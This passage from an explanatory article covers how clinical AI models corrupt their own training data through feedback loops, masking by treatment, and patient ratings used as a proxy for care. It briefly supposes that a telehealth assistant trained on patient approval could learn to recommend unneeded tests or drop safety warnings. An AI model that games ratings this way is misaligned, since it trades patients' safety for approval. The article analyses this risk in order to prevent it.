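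Some more refined methods were disappointing. Discarding only the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident worked less well than discarding a similar number at random. In 2022, Adam and colleagues tested methods that estimate how much each example helps or harms the model. These found some of the wrong labels in the income data, but none did better than chance on the credit data. Wrong labels are harder to find here than when they are scattered at random, because they fall on the patients who look most like real cases and so fit the general pattern. Two other methods helped on the intensive-care data. One gave less weight to examples that pulled the model away from a clean validation set, but it also slowed learning when there was no loop. The other, which the team recommends, corrects statistically for a known rate of false positives and takes little computation.

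The problem would be easier to manage if developers knew more about where each label came from. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their opinion of a random sample of patients just before they see the model's prediction, and again just after. If the two answers often differ, developers can leave similar cases out of training. *Shadow deployment*, in which a new version runs on live cases without clinicians seeing its output, cannot reveal the feedback loop because the output does not affect their decisions.

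*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) covers a more direct route to contamination, in which developers let an AI system write the training labels. It recommends recording the source of every label and including AI-labelled cases in random audits, instead of sending clinicians only the difficult ones. The hospital using the sepsis model could similarly record whether an alarm came before the antibiotics, so that it can at least count how many of its sepsis labels the model may have influenced.

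The discussion so far covers only mistaken alarms. Correct alarms can also distort labels when treatment prevents the illness the model predicted, but this problem needs different remedies.

### When the training data are text

A language model's contaminated training data may include whole documents. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real clinical text, had it write synthetic text, and trained a second model on that text alone. They continued this process for four generations. Each generation started from the same base model, so the deterioration they found came from the data and not from the accumulated effects of training.

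On 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. The rate of false reassurance, in which a model issues a reassuring report despite a dangerous finding, tripled to 40%. On eye-clinic notes, the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became rarer even though the vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, which would be an improvement by a simple measure of diversity.

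The experiment was much harsher than hospital conditions because no human-written text entered the loop after the first generation. It also relied partly on GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. Mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved much of the diversity, but generating more synthetic text did not. This agrees with the finding that old, clean data protect risk models. A telehealth assistant trained on star ratings could enter another feedback loop, in which it learns to seek approval, and adding real patient messages would not prevent that.

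### When repeated retraining settles down

The simulations leave open whether a loop will level off, as in the first two rows of the table, or keep growing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general answer for models whose predictions change the data that come afterwards. They describe retraining as a repeated step. If θ(*t*) stands for the current model's parameters, then θ(*t*+1) is the set of parameters with the lowest average error on the data that appear while θ(*t*) is in use. They prove that the parameters settle at a single point if

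ε < γ / β.

Each symbol measures a kind of sensitivity:

- ε is the most that the data can change when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β is how strongly a change in the data, or in the parameters, can alter the direction in which training pushes the parameters.
- γ is how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. A large γ means that the best model is clearly better than its neighbours.

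The condition requires that any change in the model lead to a smaller change in the next model. Each round multiplies the distance from the final point by at most εβ/γ, which corresponds to *a* in the recurrence. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round.

One of the paper's examples has almost the same formula as the recurrence. The chance of an outcome depends partly on a fixed effect μ and partly on the prediction, with strength ε. Repeated retraining settles at μ / (1 − ε), but the error is lowest at μ / (1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25, while the error is lowest at 0.33.

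A stable model is therefore not necessarily a good one. In the recurrence, a false-positive rate of 25% is stable. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later survey of the field, compares such stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model. Even the model with the lowest possible error may be bad for patients, because the theory considers only whether predictions match what happens next. If a prediction of death leads clinicians to stop treatment and the patient dies, the prediction counts as accurate and lowers the model's measured error.

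*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of its three assumptions fails. A logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters can satisfy the assumption about γ, but neural networks generally don't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still converge for them under a different assumption about how the data change in response to the model.

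Retraining can also become unstable when outcomes change suddenly in response to predictions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining jumps between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also shows how such sudden changes can destabilise retraining. A sepsis alarm has a threshold of this kind, since a score just above it triggers treatment and a score just below it does not. The jumps may average out across thousands of patients with different scores, but a hospital would have to check this. It would also have to estimate ε, which means finding out how its clinicians' behaviour changes when the model does.

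### Errors that carry forward within one patient's case

An error can also spread without training. If the telehealth assistant's stored note about a patient's asthma is wrong, every later reply to her may rely on it. Deleting the note fixes the problem only if nobody has acted on it or copied it elsewhere.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how such an error passes from one language model to another. They had one model rewrite a passage in each of a set of real hospital admission records. In one of two copies, it also added a possible diagnosis that nothing in the record supported. A second model then summarised both copies. The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it often occurs with the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Standard scores for summary quality showed no detectable change. The second model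 nearly always described the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed, which limits the harm. But a clinician who reviewed seven such cases that he judged to be genuine errors thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

Correcting an error partway through a case is harder than deleting a note, because the patient's condition keeps changing. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI systems on 300 cases, most of them real hospital admissions. At each stage, a system saw only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, and had to recommend tests, treatment and next steps.

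The researchers then took 150 points at which a system had made its first serious error and continued each case in several ways. A bare instruction to reconsider resolved the error in 24.8% of cases. A structured correction, which explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it, resolved 73.6%. The same explanation in ordinary prose did about as well, so the improvement came from the content of the correction rather than its format.

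Yet only 39.6% of the cases with a structured correction ended in a safe recovery, meaning that the system resolved the error, made a defensible decision and created no new potentially unsafe problem over the next two stages. In another 21.4%, the system resolved the error but then created such a problem. In the remaining 12.6% where it resolved the error, its next decision was not defensible.

New, unrelated problems were more common after a structured correction (30.2%) than after a bare rejection (19.7%), although with 150 cases the true difference could be from about 2 to 19 percentage points. The corrections were rarely at fault. Chen and colleagues think the systems kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Their evidence is that more of the new problems involved claims that the current evidence did not support, 21% compared with 13% after a bare rejection.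 These are judgements of potential harm in replayed cases, and clinicians often disagreed about what counted as harmful.

No model learned anything in this experiment, so it is not an example of label contamination. But developers do use clinicians' corrections as training data, and a correction that is right one day may be wrong the next. Each training example therefore needs to include the evidence available when the clinician made the correction, or the model may learn to give the same answer when the evidence has changed.

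## When successful treatment hides the risk

A correct alarm can also spoil training data. Suppose the sepsis model flags a patient as likely to die, and her doctors treat her in time. Her record then shows dangerous vital signs followed by survival. This is *masking by treatment*, in which a true risk disappears from the data because the model's alarm led to successful treatment.

With masking, every label is true, whereas label contamination involves false labels, such as a record that says a dehydrated patient had sepsis. The treated patient did survive, and a clinician who audited her chart would find nothing to correct. The error occurs during training, when the program pairs her vital signs with her survival without accounting for the alarm and the treatment in between. Masking can therefore stop alarms for the patients they help most, while contamination makes alarms more frequent.

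### A worked example

Suppose the hospital's model estimates the risk of death and alerts the ward team when it exceeds 30%. One group of patients has a 40% risk under usual care. The model flags them, the team treats them early, and their death rate falls to 20%. The hospital then retrains the model on records from this period. The new version correctly estimates that 20% of such patients die, which is below the threshold, so the alerts stop and the death rate returns to 40%.

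If each version trains only on the records from the period before it, the cycle repeats:

| Period | Predicted risk | Alert | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | – | no | 400 |
| Original model | 40% | yes | 200 |
| After 1 retraining | 20% | no | 400 |
| After 2 | 40% | yes | 200 |
| After 3 | 20% | no | 400 |

The retrained versions average 300 deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with 200 if the hospital had locked the original model. Keeping old records helps, as it does with contamination, but it may not help enough. Equal numbers of records from before and after the model's introduction would give a predicted risk of 30%, which is exactly the threshold.

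Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this problem to flu vaccination. A high risk of flu justifies a vaccination campaign, the campaign lowers the risk, and someone who looks only at the new figures might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine. They prove that a repeatedly retrained model's predictions can settle on one value or alternate between two.

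Predictions can settle if doctors adjust treatment gradually instead of reacting to a threshold. Suppose that each percentage point of predicted risk leads to enough treatment to remove half a point of actual risk. If *p*(*t*) is the prediction after *t* rounds of retraining, then

*p*(*t*+1) = 0.40 − 0.5 × *p*(*t*).

The predictions start at 40%, go to 20%, 30% and 25%, and settle near 27%. The model is then accurate, because about 27% of patients do die. But the original model's higher score prompted stronger treatment, which kept deaths at 20%, so about 67 more patients per 1,000 die with the retrained model.

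### Success that looks like failure

When treatment hides the risk, it also misleads anyone who monitors the model. If the model predicts that 40% of patients will die and treatment lowers that to 20%, the model seems to overestimate the risk twofold. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model appears to degrade. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) that clinicians may lose trust in such a model and stop using it even though it is preventing harm.

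Automatic recalibration would make things worse. A program that updates the model whenever predicted and observed deaths diverge would wrongly lower the predicted risk of death from 40% to 20%. The mathematical guarantee for online recalibration would not prevent this error, because it covers only the accuracy of predictions about patients whom the alarm has already helped.

A hospital may be unable to tell from its ordinary records whether a model is succeeding or failing. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined live predictions of readmission at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from 2018 to 2022. In the final year of that period, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to the number the model predicted. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean better care or a less accurate model.

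### The simulations by Vaid and colleagues

The best-known study of the problem is a simulation published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. Its preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), gives the most detail. The researchers used about 130,000 critical care admissions to hospitals in New York and Boston. When a model correctly predicted a death or a kidney injury, they changed a chosen share of those outcomes, from 5% to 75%, to "did not happen", as if a doctor had acted on the warning and prevented it.

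They simulated three scenarios. In the first, a hospital uses a model to predict death, then retrains it. In the second, it uses a model to predict acute kidney injury and later builds a new model to predict death. In the third, it uses both models at once. The table combines examples from the preprint with the range of losses in the published version, as reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*. These losses are relative, so a fall from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39%.

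| Scenario | Measure | Published loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining after use | Specificity | 9–39% | 0.44 to 0.27, with 5% of correctly predicted deaths prevented |
| New model after an earlier one | Specificity | 8–15% | 0.63 to 0.54, with 50% of correctly predicted kidney injuries prevented |
| Two models at once | Effective accuracy | 1–28% | 0.49 to 0.35 for the death model, with 75% of correct warnings acted on |

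Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who get no alarm. In the first example, it falls from 44% to 27%, so false alarms rise from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors, although AUROC falls only from 0.82 to 0.74. Retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example.

The second scenario shows that masking can also affect models built later. Of 1,074 deaths in the New York training data, 404 followed soon after a kidney injury. When the simulated kidney model was effective half the time, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The new model for predicting death therefore trained on many patients who had looked dangerously ill but survived, and nothing in the data showed that the kidney model had helped to save them.

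The third scenario involves outdated predictions rather than masking. If a doctor acts on the kidney model's warning, the patient's condition changes, and the death model's prediction is out of date. The simulation treats the other prediction as invalid whenever this happens, even if the treatment would barely have changed it. That rule largely explains the loss at high rates of use. Recalculating the predictions after each change in treatment would avoid the loss, but would require new measurements.

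The 39% loss in the first scenario also doesn't measure masking alone. Vaid and colleagues assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly rated as low risk would die because staff neglected them. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model catches 90 of them, preventing 5% of those deaths changes four or five labels. With a specificity of 0.44, the model correctly clears 396 survivors, and neglect turns about four of them into deaths. Neglect could therefore account for nearly half of the changed labels. Each of these labels could also damage the model more than a prevented death does, because the researchers set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and deaths among low-scoring patients force that threshold down. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs the model even without neglect.

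The simulation also changed outcomes at a fixed rate, whereas real treatment helps some patients much more than others. The simulation is good evidence that masking can damage a model when few predictions change care, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a particular hospital should expect.

### How strong masking is in real hospitals

There is little direct evidence from live systems that successful treatment hides patients' risk from a retrained model. To show this, a hospital would have to retrain a model on outcomes the model had influenced, then compare it with one trained on outcomes the first model had not influenced. The available deployment studies measure whether alerts help patients, which gives some indication of how much risk the alerts could hide.

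An alarm can hide a patient's risk only if it changes outcomes, and whether it does is often uncertain. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers 12 groups that tried or introduced models to predict deterioration in hospital patients. Five groups reported hospital mortality, which fell in four, but the fall was statistically significant in only one.

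The sepsis alert TREWS seems to have reduced mortality. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians' responses were not randomised, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the reduction.

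An effect of that size, much smaller than the one in the worked example, would reduce a 40% risk to 32.5%. That is still above the threshold, so the alert would continue after retraining. Only patients with an untreated risk between 30% and about 37% would lose it. This masking would be easy to overlook because the alert would still work for the sickest patients.

Favourable results for retraining often come from records that cannot reveal masking. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), retraining every six months raised an emergency department model's AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893 over six years of past records. That result supports retraining as a remedy for drift, but the simulation cannot test for masking because the model's predictions could not affect the care of patients in old records.

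### Recording which alerts changed care

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which predictions clinicians saw and acted on. Developers can then leave those patients out of training, or add an input recording that a warning came before the outcome. In their simulations, these measures mostly restored the precision of the retrained death model's alarms but not the model's specificity. Models relied too heavily on the extra input, and leaving patients out removed many of the scarce examples of severe illness. Discarding flagged patients was the most effective remedy in simulations by Adam and colleagues, but the problem there was false labels.

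Treatment records have to be in place before the alerts start. Without them, a developer may have to discard every patient with a positive prediction. Even with them, if a doctor orders antibiotics ten minutes after an alert, the log can't show whether she had already decided to. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a full record of treatments rarely shows how far the score caused them.

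### Estimating the risk without treatment

Another remedy is to predict what would happen to a patient without the extra treatment. In the simplest case, if a share *q* of patients get the treatment and it removes a fraction *e* of their risk, then

untreated risk = observed risk / (1 − *q* × *e*).

In the worked example, everyone gets the treatment (*q* = 1) and it halves the risk (*e* = 0.5), so an observed risk of 20% gives the correct untreated risk of 40%. But if the hospital believed treatment removed only 30% of the risk, it would calculate 29%, and the alert would stop. The method therefore needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Balcarcel and colleagues say this estimate should ideally come from a randomised trial, because estimates from ordinary records require strong assumptions about why some patients got treatment.

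Training only on flagged patients whom doctors did not treat doesn't solve this problem, because doctors can pick out the sicker patients to treat. Suppose that 1,000 patients all have a score of 40%, but half of them look much worse to doctors. The doctors treat these 500, whose untreated risk is 60%, and leave the other 500, whose risk is 20%. A model trained on the untreated half would predict 20%, the same wrong answer as before.

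Statisticians can correct for such differences by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. This fails when a group has almost no untreated patients, and it is unreliable when clinicians' trust in the model changes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that untreated patients can still help detect change if treatment decisions depend only on recorded information, or if the difference in risk between untreated patients and everyone with the same score stays constant over time. In the example, that difference is 20 percentage points. If it stays at 20 while deaths among untreated patients rise from 20% to 25%, the hospital can conclude that the underlying risk has risen by five points. It still can't learn from these patients alone that the risk was originally 40%.

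### Withholding alerts at random

Randomisation removes the need to guess why some patients went untreated. A *holdout set* is a randomly chosen group whose scores clinicians never see. These patients get usual care, and developers train the next version on their outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose the size of the group by minimising the total cost

*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*),

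where *N* is the number of patients and *n* the number held out. The average cost of care without the score is *k*₁, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost with a score trained on *n* patients. A larger holdout set gives a more accurate score, but more patients go without it.

The study estimated the best holdout size for a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave a best size of 10,271, or 2.6%, and another gave 13,313. These estimates are only illustrative because they used synthetic data. Under typical assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so large health systems can hold out a smaller share of patients than small ones.

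The holdout patients must really get usual care. If doctors learn from the alerts which signs the model treats as dangerous, they may look for the same signs in patients without scores. Randomising whole wards or practices reduces this problem but requires more patients. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) sets out such a trial in 181 primary care practices. In practices assigned to usual care, the trial identifies patients who would have triggered an alert but does not show the alert to their clinicians. The trial is designed to test the alerts, but such a comparison group could also supply training data in which treatment prompted by alerts does not hide the risk.

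### The ethics of withholding

The objection to withholding alerts is that a hospital should not hide a warning that could save a patient's life. In the worked example, withholding alerts from 100 patients would lead to about 20 extra deaths. The hospital would estimate the untreated risk at 40%, give or take 10 percentage points, which is barely precise enough to show that the risk exceeds 30%.

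Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout set limits the harm to a few people, while a badly updated model harms everyone who depends on it. If the hospital has 1,000 such patients per period, the masked update causes 200 deaths and the holdout set causes 20. But that comparison assumes the hospital has to update. If nothing has drifted, it can keep the original model and avoid these deaths. A lower total also doesn't explain why the 100 patients in the holdout set should bear the risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that holdout sets are unsuitable where going without a score is unacceptable for even one person, and find them easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay.

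Withholding alerts is easier to defend before anyone knows whether they work. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial with 15,965 patients, in which doctors received alerts based on heart tracings for some patients and not for others. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the first group and 4.3% of the second had died. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 56 extra deaths among patients without alerts. Before the trial, nobody could be sure that the alerts would save lives rather than waste doctors' time. Now that there is good evidence of a benefit, withholding the same alerts merely to get training data would be much harder to justify.

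Hospitals can reduce the harm from randomising by doing it only where the stakes are low, for example among patients close to the alert threshold. These patients benefit less from an alert on average, and unnecessary antibiotics also cause harm. But hospitals then learn little about patients at higher risk. Oversight of these trials varies. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* reports a 2025 trial in which software randomised 333 hospital patients, and the ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles decided that the project did not need its approval. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (2026) describes a London trial of alerts suggesting that patients with heart failure drink less. This trial also ran inside the health record, but it had an ethics committee's approval and included a consent step.

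It may be possible to measure an alert's effect without a lottery. If the alert threshold is 30%, a patient with a risk of 30.1% gets an alert and a similar patient at 29.9% does not, so comparing the outcomes of such patients shows what the alert does. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to models and thresholds that change, by calculating the score each patient would have had under other versions. In one simulation, the estimate was that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, when the true figure was 24.7. The method estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold, and it requires that crossing the threshold determines who gets the intervention. It has not yet been tested in a live hospital.

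Staggered introduction is easier to accept, because every ward eventually gets the alerts. The hospital switches them on in a few wards at a time, in random order, and the wards still waiting provide outcomes without alerts over the same months. This overlap matters because other changes in the hospital can also affect outcomes. In the one study in the deterioration review with a significant fall in mortality, researchers compared ten months of silent running with ten months of live alerts. Deaths also fell among patients whom the model never flagged, so something else in the hospital had probably changed. However, once the last ward has switched on, there are no more unmasked data. A hospital that wants to retrain the model two years later must either withhold some alerts again or rely on an estimate of the treatment's effect.

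## What a patient rating measures

Patient ratings are quick and nearly free to collect, while outcomes that a model's own alerts have not influenced are slow and expensive to collect. Developers use ratings as a *proxy*, or measurable substitute, for good care. How well ratings reflect good care depends on what patients can judge and which patients respond.

### What patients can and cannot judge

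When the telehealth assistant tells a patient with a cough to rest at home, she knows whether she understood the advice, whether the tone was respectful and whether the reply answered her question. The survey researcher Hays argues that patients are the best or only source of information on some important aspects of care, and probably no one else could report whether an explanation made sense to her.

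A patient who asks an assistant about her cough cannot tell whether it is early pneumonia. If the assistant misses the pneumonia and advises rest, the advice reads the same to her as it would if she had a cold. Researchers who ask lay people to rate medical chatbots face the same limit. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues started with more than 20 qualities that earlier work had used to evaluate such systems. They removed those that require medical expertise to judge, including how harmful a reply might be and whether it follows clinical guidelines.

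Patients care about clinical results once they know them. *Understanding satisfaction and dissatisfaction of patients with telemedicine during the COVID-19 pandemic*, based on interviews with 20 patients in Poland, lists better health among the reasons for satisfaction and misdiagnosis among the reasons for dissatisfaction. But most ratings come too early to reflect those results, and asking the same question a week later would measure something different.

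### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Coughs and colds are a good test of ratings because many patients hope for antibiotics, but most of these infections are viral and antibiotics don't help. Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic analysed 8,437 telemedicine visits for respiratory infections with 85 doctors between January 2013 and August 2016. According to HealthExec's *RTI patients prescribed antibiotics during virtual visits more satisfied than others*, the doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 66.1% of visits, another drug in 15.5% and nothing in 18.3%. Patients gave five stars to 90.9% of the visits with an antibiotic and 72.5% of those with no prescription. WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles* reports that no other factor was as strongly associated with satisfaction. In the same article, a paediatrician said that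 the doctors prescribed antibiotics about twice as often as bacterial infection rates would justify.

Charles Foster and others at the same clinic then studied 12,842 visits by children and teenagers, whose parents gave the star ratings. After adjusting for other differences between visits, they found a similar pattern but a smaller gap, according to CIDRAP News' *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns*.

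The third study, *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024), examined visits to Included Health, a US company that provides care by video and was trying to prescribe fewer antibiotics. It included only visits for bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection such as a cold, for which antibiotics are never indicated. The company's clinicians had all completed training in antibiotic stewardship, which means prescribing antibiotics only where they help. The training included role play on explaining to a patient why she doesn't need one. Clinicians still prescribed antibiotics in 14.8% of the 47,695 rated visits.

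| Study | Five stars, no prescription | Five stars, other drug | Five stars, antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and colleagues, adults | 72.5% | 86% | 90.9% |
| Foster and colleagues, children | 80.8% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Kambam and colleagues, adults | 92.4% | 95.6% | 97.7% |

More than 95% of the rated visits at Included Health received five stars, so clinicians can refuse most requests for antibiotics and keep their patients happy. The training may partly explain this, but the study did not compare these clinicians with untrained ones. Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences between the groups matter in practice.

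Even small differences in ratings probably matter to a developer who wants to learn from them, because when nearly everyone gives five stars, most of the information is in the few low scores. Patients gave one star after 2.4% of visits without a prescription and 0.1% of visits with an antibiotic, a 17-fold difference. Visits without a prescription made up 23% of the total but produced 265 of the 396 one-star ratings. Since no patient in the study needed an antibiotic, the worst scores came disproportionately from patients whose clinicians had been right not to prescribe one.

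### The incentive to prescribe

Suppose that the figures from Martinez's study are causal and that every visit ends in either an antibiotic or nothing. If *x* is the share of visits with an antibiotic, the percentage of five-star ratings is

72.5 + 18.4*x*.

Raising *x* from 20% to 66% increases the share of five-star ratings from 76.2% to 84.6%, or about 8.5 points. Per 1,000 visits, that is 460 more courses of antibiotics and about 85 more five-star ratings, or between five and six more courses for each extra five-star rating. The same change would add 5.8 points with the paediatric figures and 2.4 points with those from Included Health.

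Gains of this size can matter to a doctor. Martinez told WHYY that patients on the platform often distinguish between a doctor with 4.7 stars and one with 4.9. Her team suggested leaving visits for respiratory infections out of doctors' overall scores, because the incentive to prescribe is too strong. Doctors can respond to it less harmfully by prescribing a drug other than an antibiotic, which in Martinez's figures brings 13.5 of the 18.4 points compared with prescribing nothing. The telehealth assistant cannot prescribe, but if its developers trained it for patients' approval, it could similarly learn to recommend appointments and tests that patients want but don't need.

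### Whether the association is causal

The calculation assumes that the prescription itself produces the higher rating, but the patient's diagnosis could influence both. In a companion study of the same telemedicine service over the same period, sinusitis accounted for 49% of 13,438 visits for respiratory infections (I.M. Matters, *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing*, 2018). Sinusitis sometimes calls for antibiotics, and a patient may be happier with a definite diagnosis than with being told she has a cold. At Included Health, clinicians prescribed antibiotics for 30% of patients with bronchitis and 10% of those with other upper respiratory infections, and the patients with bronchitis were also more likely to give five stars. Kambam and colleagues suggest that a more serious-sounding diagnosis made these patients feel that their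 symptoms were real.

The odds of a five-star rating (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 3.4 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. Adjusting for diagnosis, visit length, and patient and clinician characteristics reduced the ratio to 2.56.

A rating also depends on what the patient hoped for. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* followed outpatients with an acute cough in several countries and found that 95% were satisfied with their consultation. Going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for one, not among those who merely expected one. Clinicians' guesses about whether each patient was satisfied matched the patients' answers hardly more often than chance. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic to avoid a bad rating will therefore often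 give it to someone who would have been satisfied without one.

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. *Immediate versus delayed versus no antibiotics for respiratory infections* (Spurling, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 12 trials with 3,968 participants. Some doctors gave a *delayed prescription*, with advice to wait at least 48 hours before using it. In trials that compared immediate with delayed prescriptions, 91% of patients with immediate prescriptions and 86% with delayed ones were satisfied, a difference that could be due to chance. In trials that compared delayed prescriptions with none, 87% of patients with delayed prescriptions and 82% with none were satisfied, a statistically significant difference.

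Adding the two gaps gives a difference of about 10 points between an immediate antibiotic and none, roughly half the gap in Martinez's study. At that rate, raising the antibiotic share from 20% to 66% would add about 4.6 points. This estimate is rough because it combines results from separate trials and because satisfaction is not the same as a five-star rating. Some participants also had ear infections or sore throats, for which immediate antibiotics modestly eased symptoms, so part of their satisfaction may reflect real relief. Still, based on the trials, some of the association is probably causal.

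They also suggest that patients value the offer of an antibiotic as much as the drug. Only 30% of patients with a delayed prescription took antibiotics, compared with 93% of those with an immediate one, but satisfaction was nearly the same in both groups. Good explanations can help too. In Foster's study, longer visits raised the odds of five stars only when the doctor did not prescribe an antibiotic, as one would expect if doctors spent the extra time explaining why. Kambam and colleagues looked for the same pattern at Included Health, but found that an extra minute helped equally whatever the clinician prescribed.

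### How people rate AI advice

The antibiotic studies concern human doctors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay people can tell good AI advice from bad. They took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the answers into high-accuracy (56%) and low-accuracy (44%) groups. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers from doctors.

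In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source:

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

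Shekar and colleagues emphasise that people rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Comparing accurate with inaccurate AI answers is more relevant to whether ratings are valid. The accurate answers scored only 0.26 points higher on satisfaction, while scores within each group had a standard deviation of more than a point. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an accurate answer would be higher than one of an inaccurate answer about 56% of the time.

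The study has several weaknesses. It tested GPT-3, a very old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder for a patient to notice. The answers were only about 45 words long. Participants imagined being the patient, so they had no symptoms of their own to compare with the answer. The low-accuracy group also includes answers that most of the physicians marked "maybe" and none marked wrong, so it is less surprising that lay people accepted them.

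Physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while another group who did not know the source rated the two about equally. The comparison is weak because the groups were small and made up of different people, three in one and six in the other. It is still a good reason to hide the source from clinicians who grade an AI system.

A rating with so little connection to accuracy can still help reviewers find errors. Suppose patients give the telehealth assistant a thumbs-up for 95% of its good replies and 87% of its harmful ones, the shares that Shekar's participants judged valid. If ten of its 10,000 daily conversations were harmful, patients would give about 500 thumbs-down a day, one or two of them to harmful conversations. Clinicians who reviewed 100 of the thumbs-down conversations each day would find a harmful one about every four days, compared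 with every ten days if they chose at random. But reviewers who read only thumbs-down conversations would miss the 87% of harmful ones that got a thumbs-up.

Huang and colleagues studied what drives satisfaction with a more recent model, GPT-4o. They showed 191 US caregivers of children the model's replies to questions about childhood infections. The model wrote four versions of each reply: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. In 1,146 evaluations, the caregivers scored replies on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction.

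Before rating the replies, more than 80% of the caregivers had said that accuracy and credibility were of high or very high importance, and nearly half had put empathy in the lowest two categories. In their ratings, however, usefulness and thoroughness counted for more than accuracy or credibility. One extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher overall score by 2.53, and one for thoroughness by 2.15, compared with 1.81 for accuracy and 1.75 for readability and style. Credibility (1.52) had about the same effect as empathy (1.48). The accuracy score itself was the caregivers' impression of whether a reply was correct. They also scored every quality at the same time, so someone who liked a reply may have scored it higher on all of them.

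The caregivers' comments show that they noticed some things that affect safety. Several complained when a reply did not say which symptoms to watch for or when to seek help, and one thought such vague guidance could delay a trip to the emergency department. They welcomed disclaimers in replies about doses or serious symptoms, but some found them patronising in replies to simple questions. A developer might therefore get higher ratings by removing warnings from routine replies, which would be dangerous when a question looks routine only because the parent left out a symptom.

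Caregivers also differed in how generously they scored. By the study's estimates, a caregiver one standard deviation more generous than average had about twice the odds of giving the same reply a higher score. This effect is nearly as large as that of an extra point for thoroughness, so a single rating may depend as much on the caregiver as on the reply's content.

### Who rates and who stays silent

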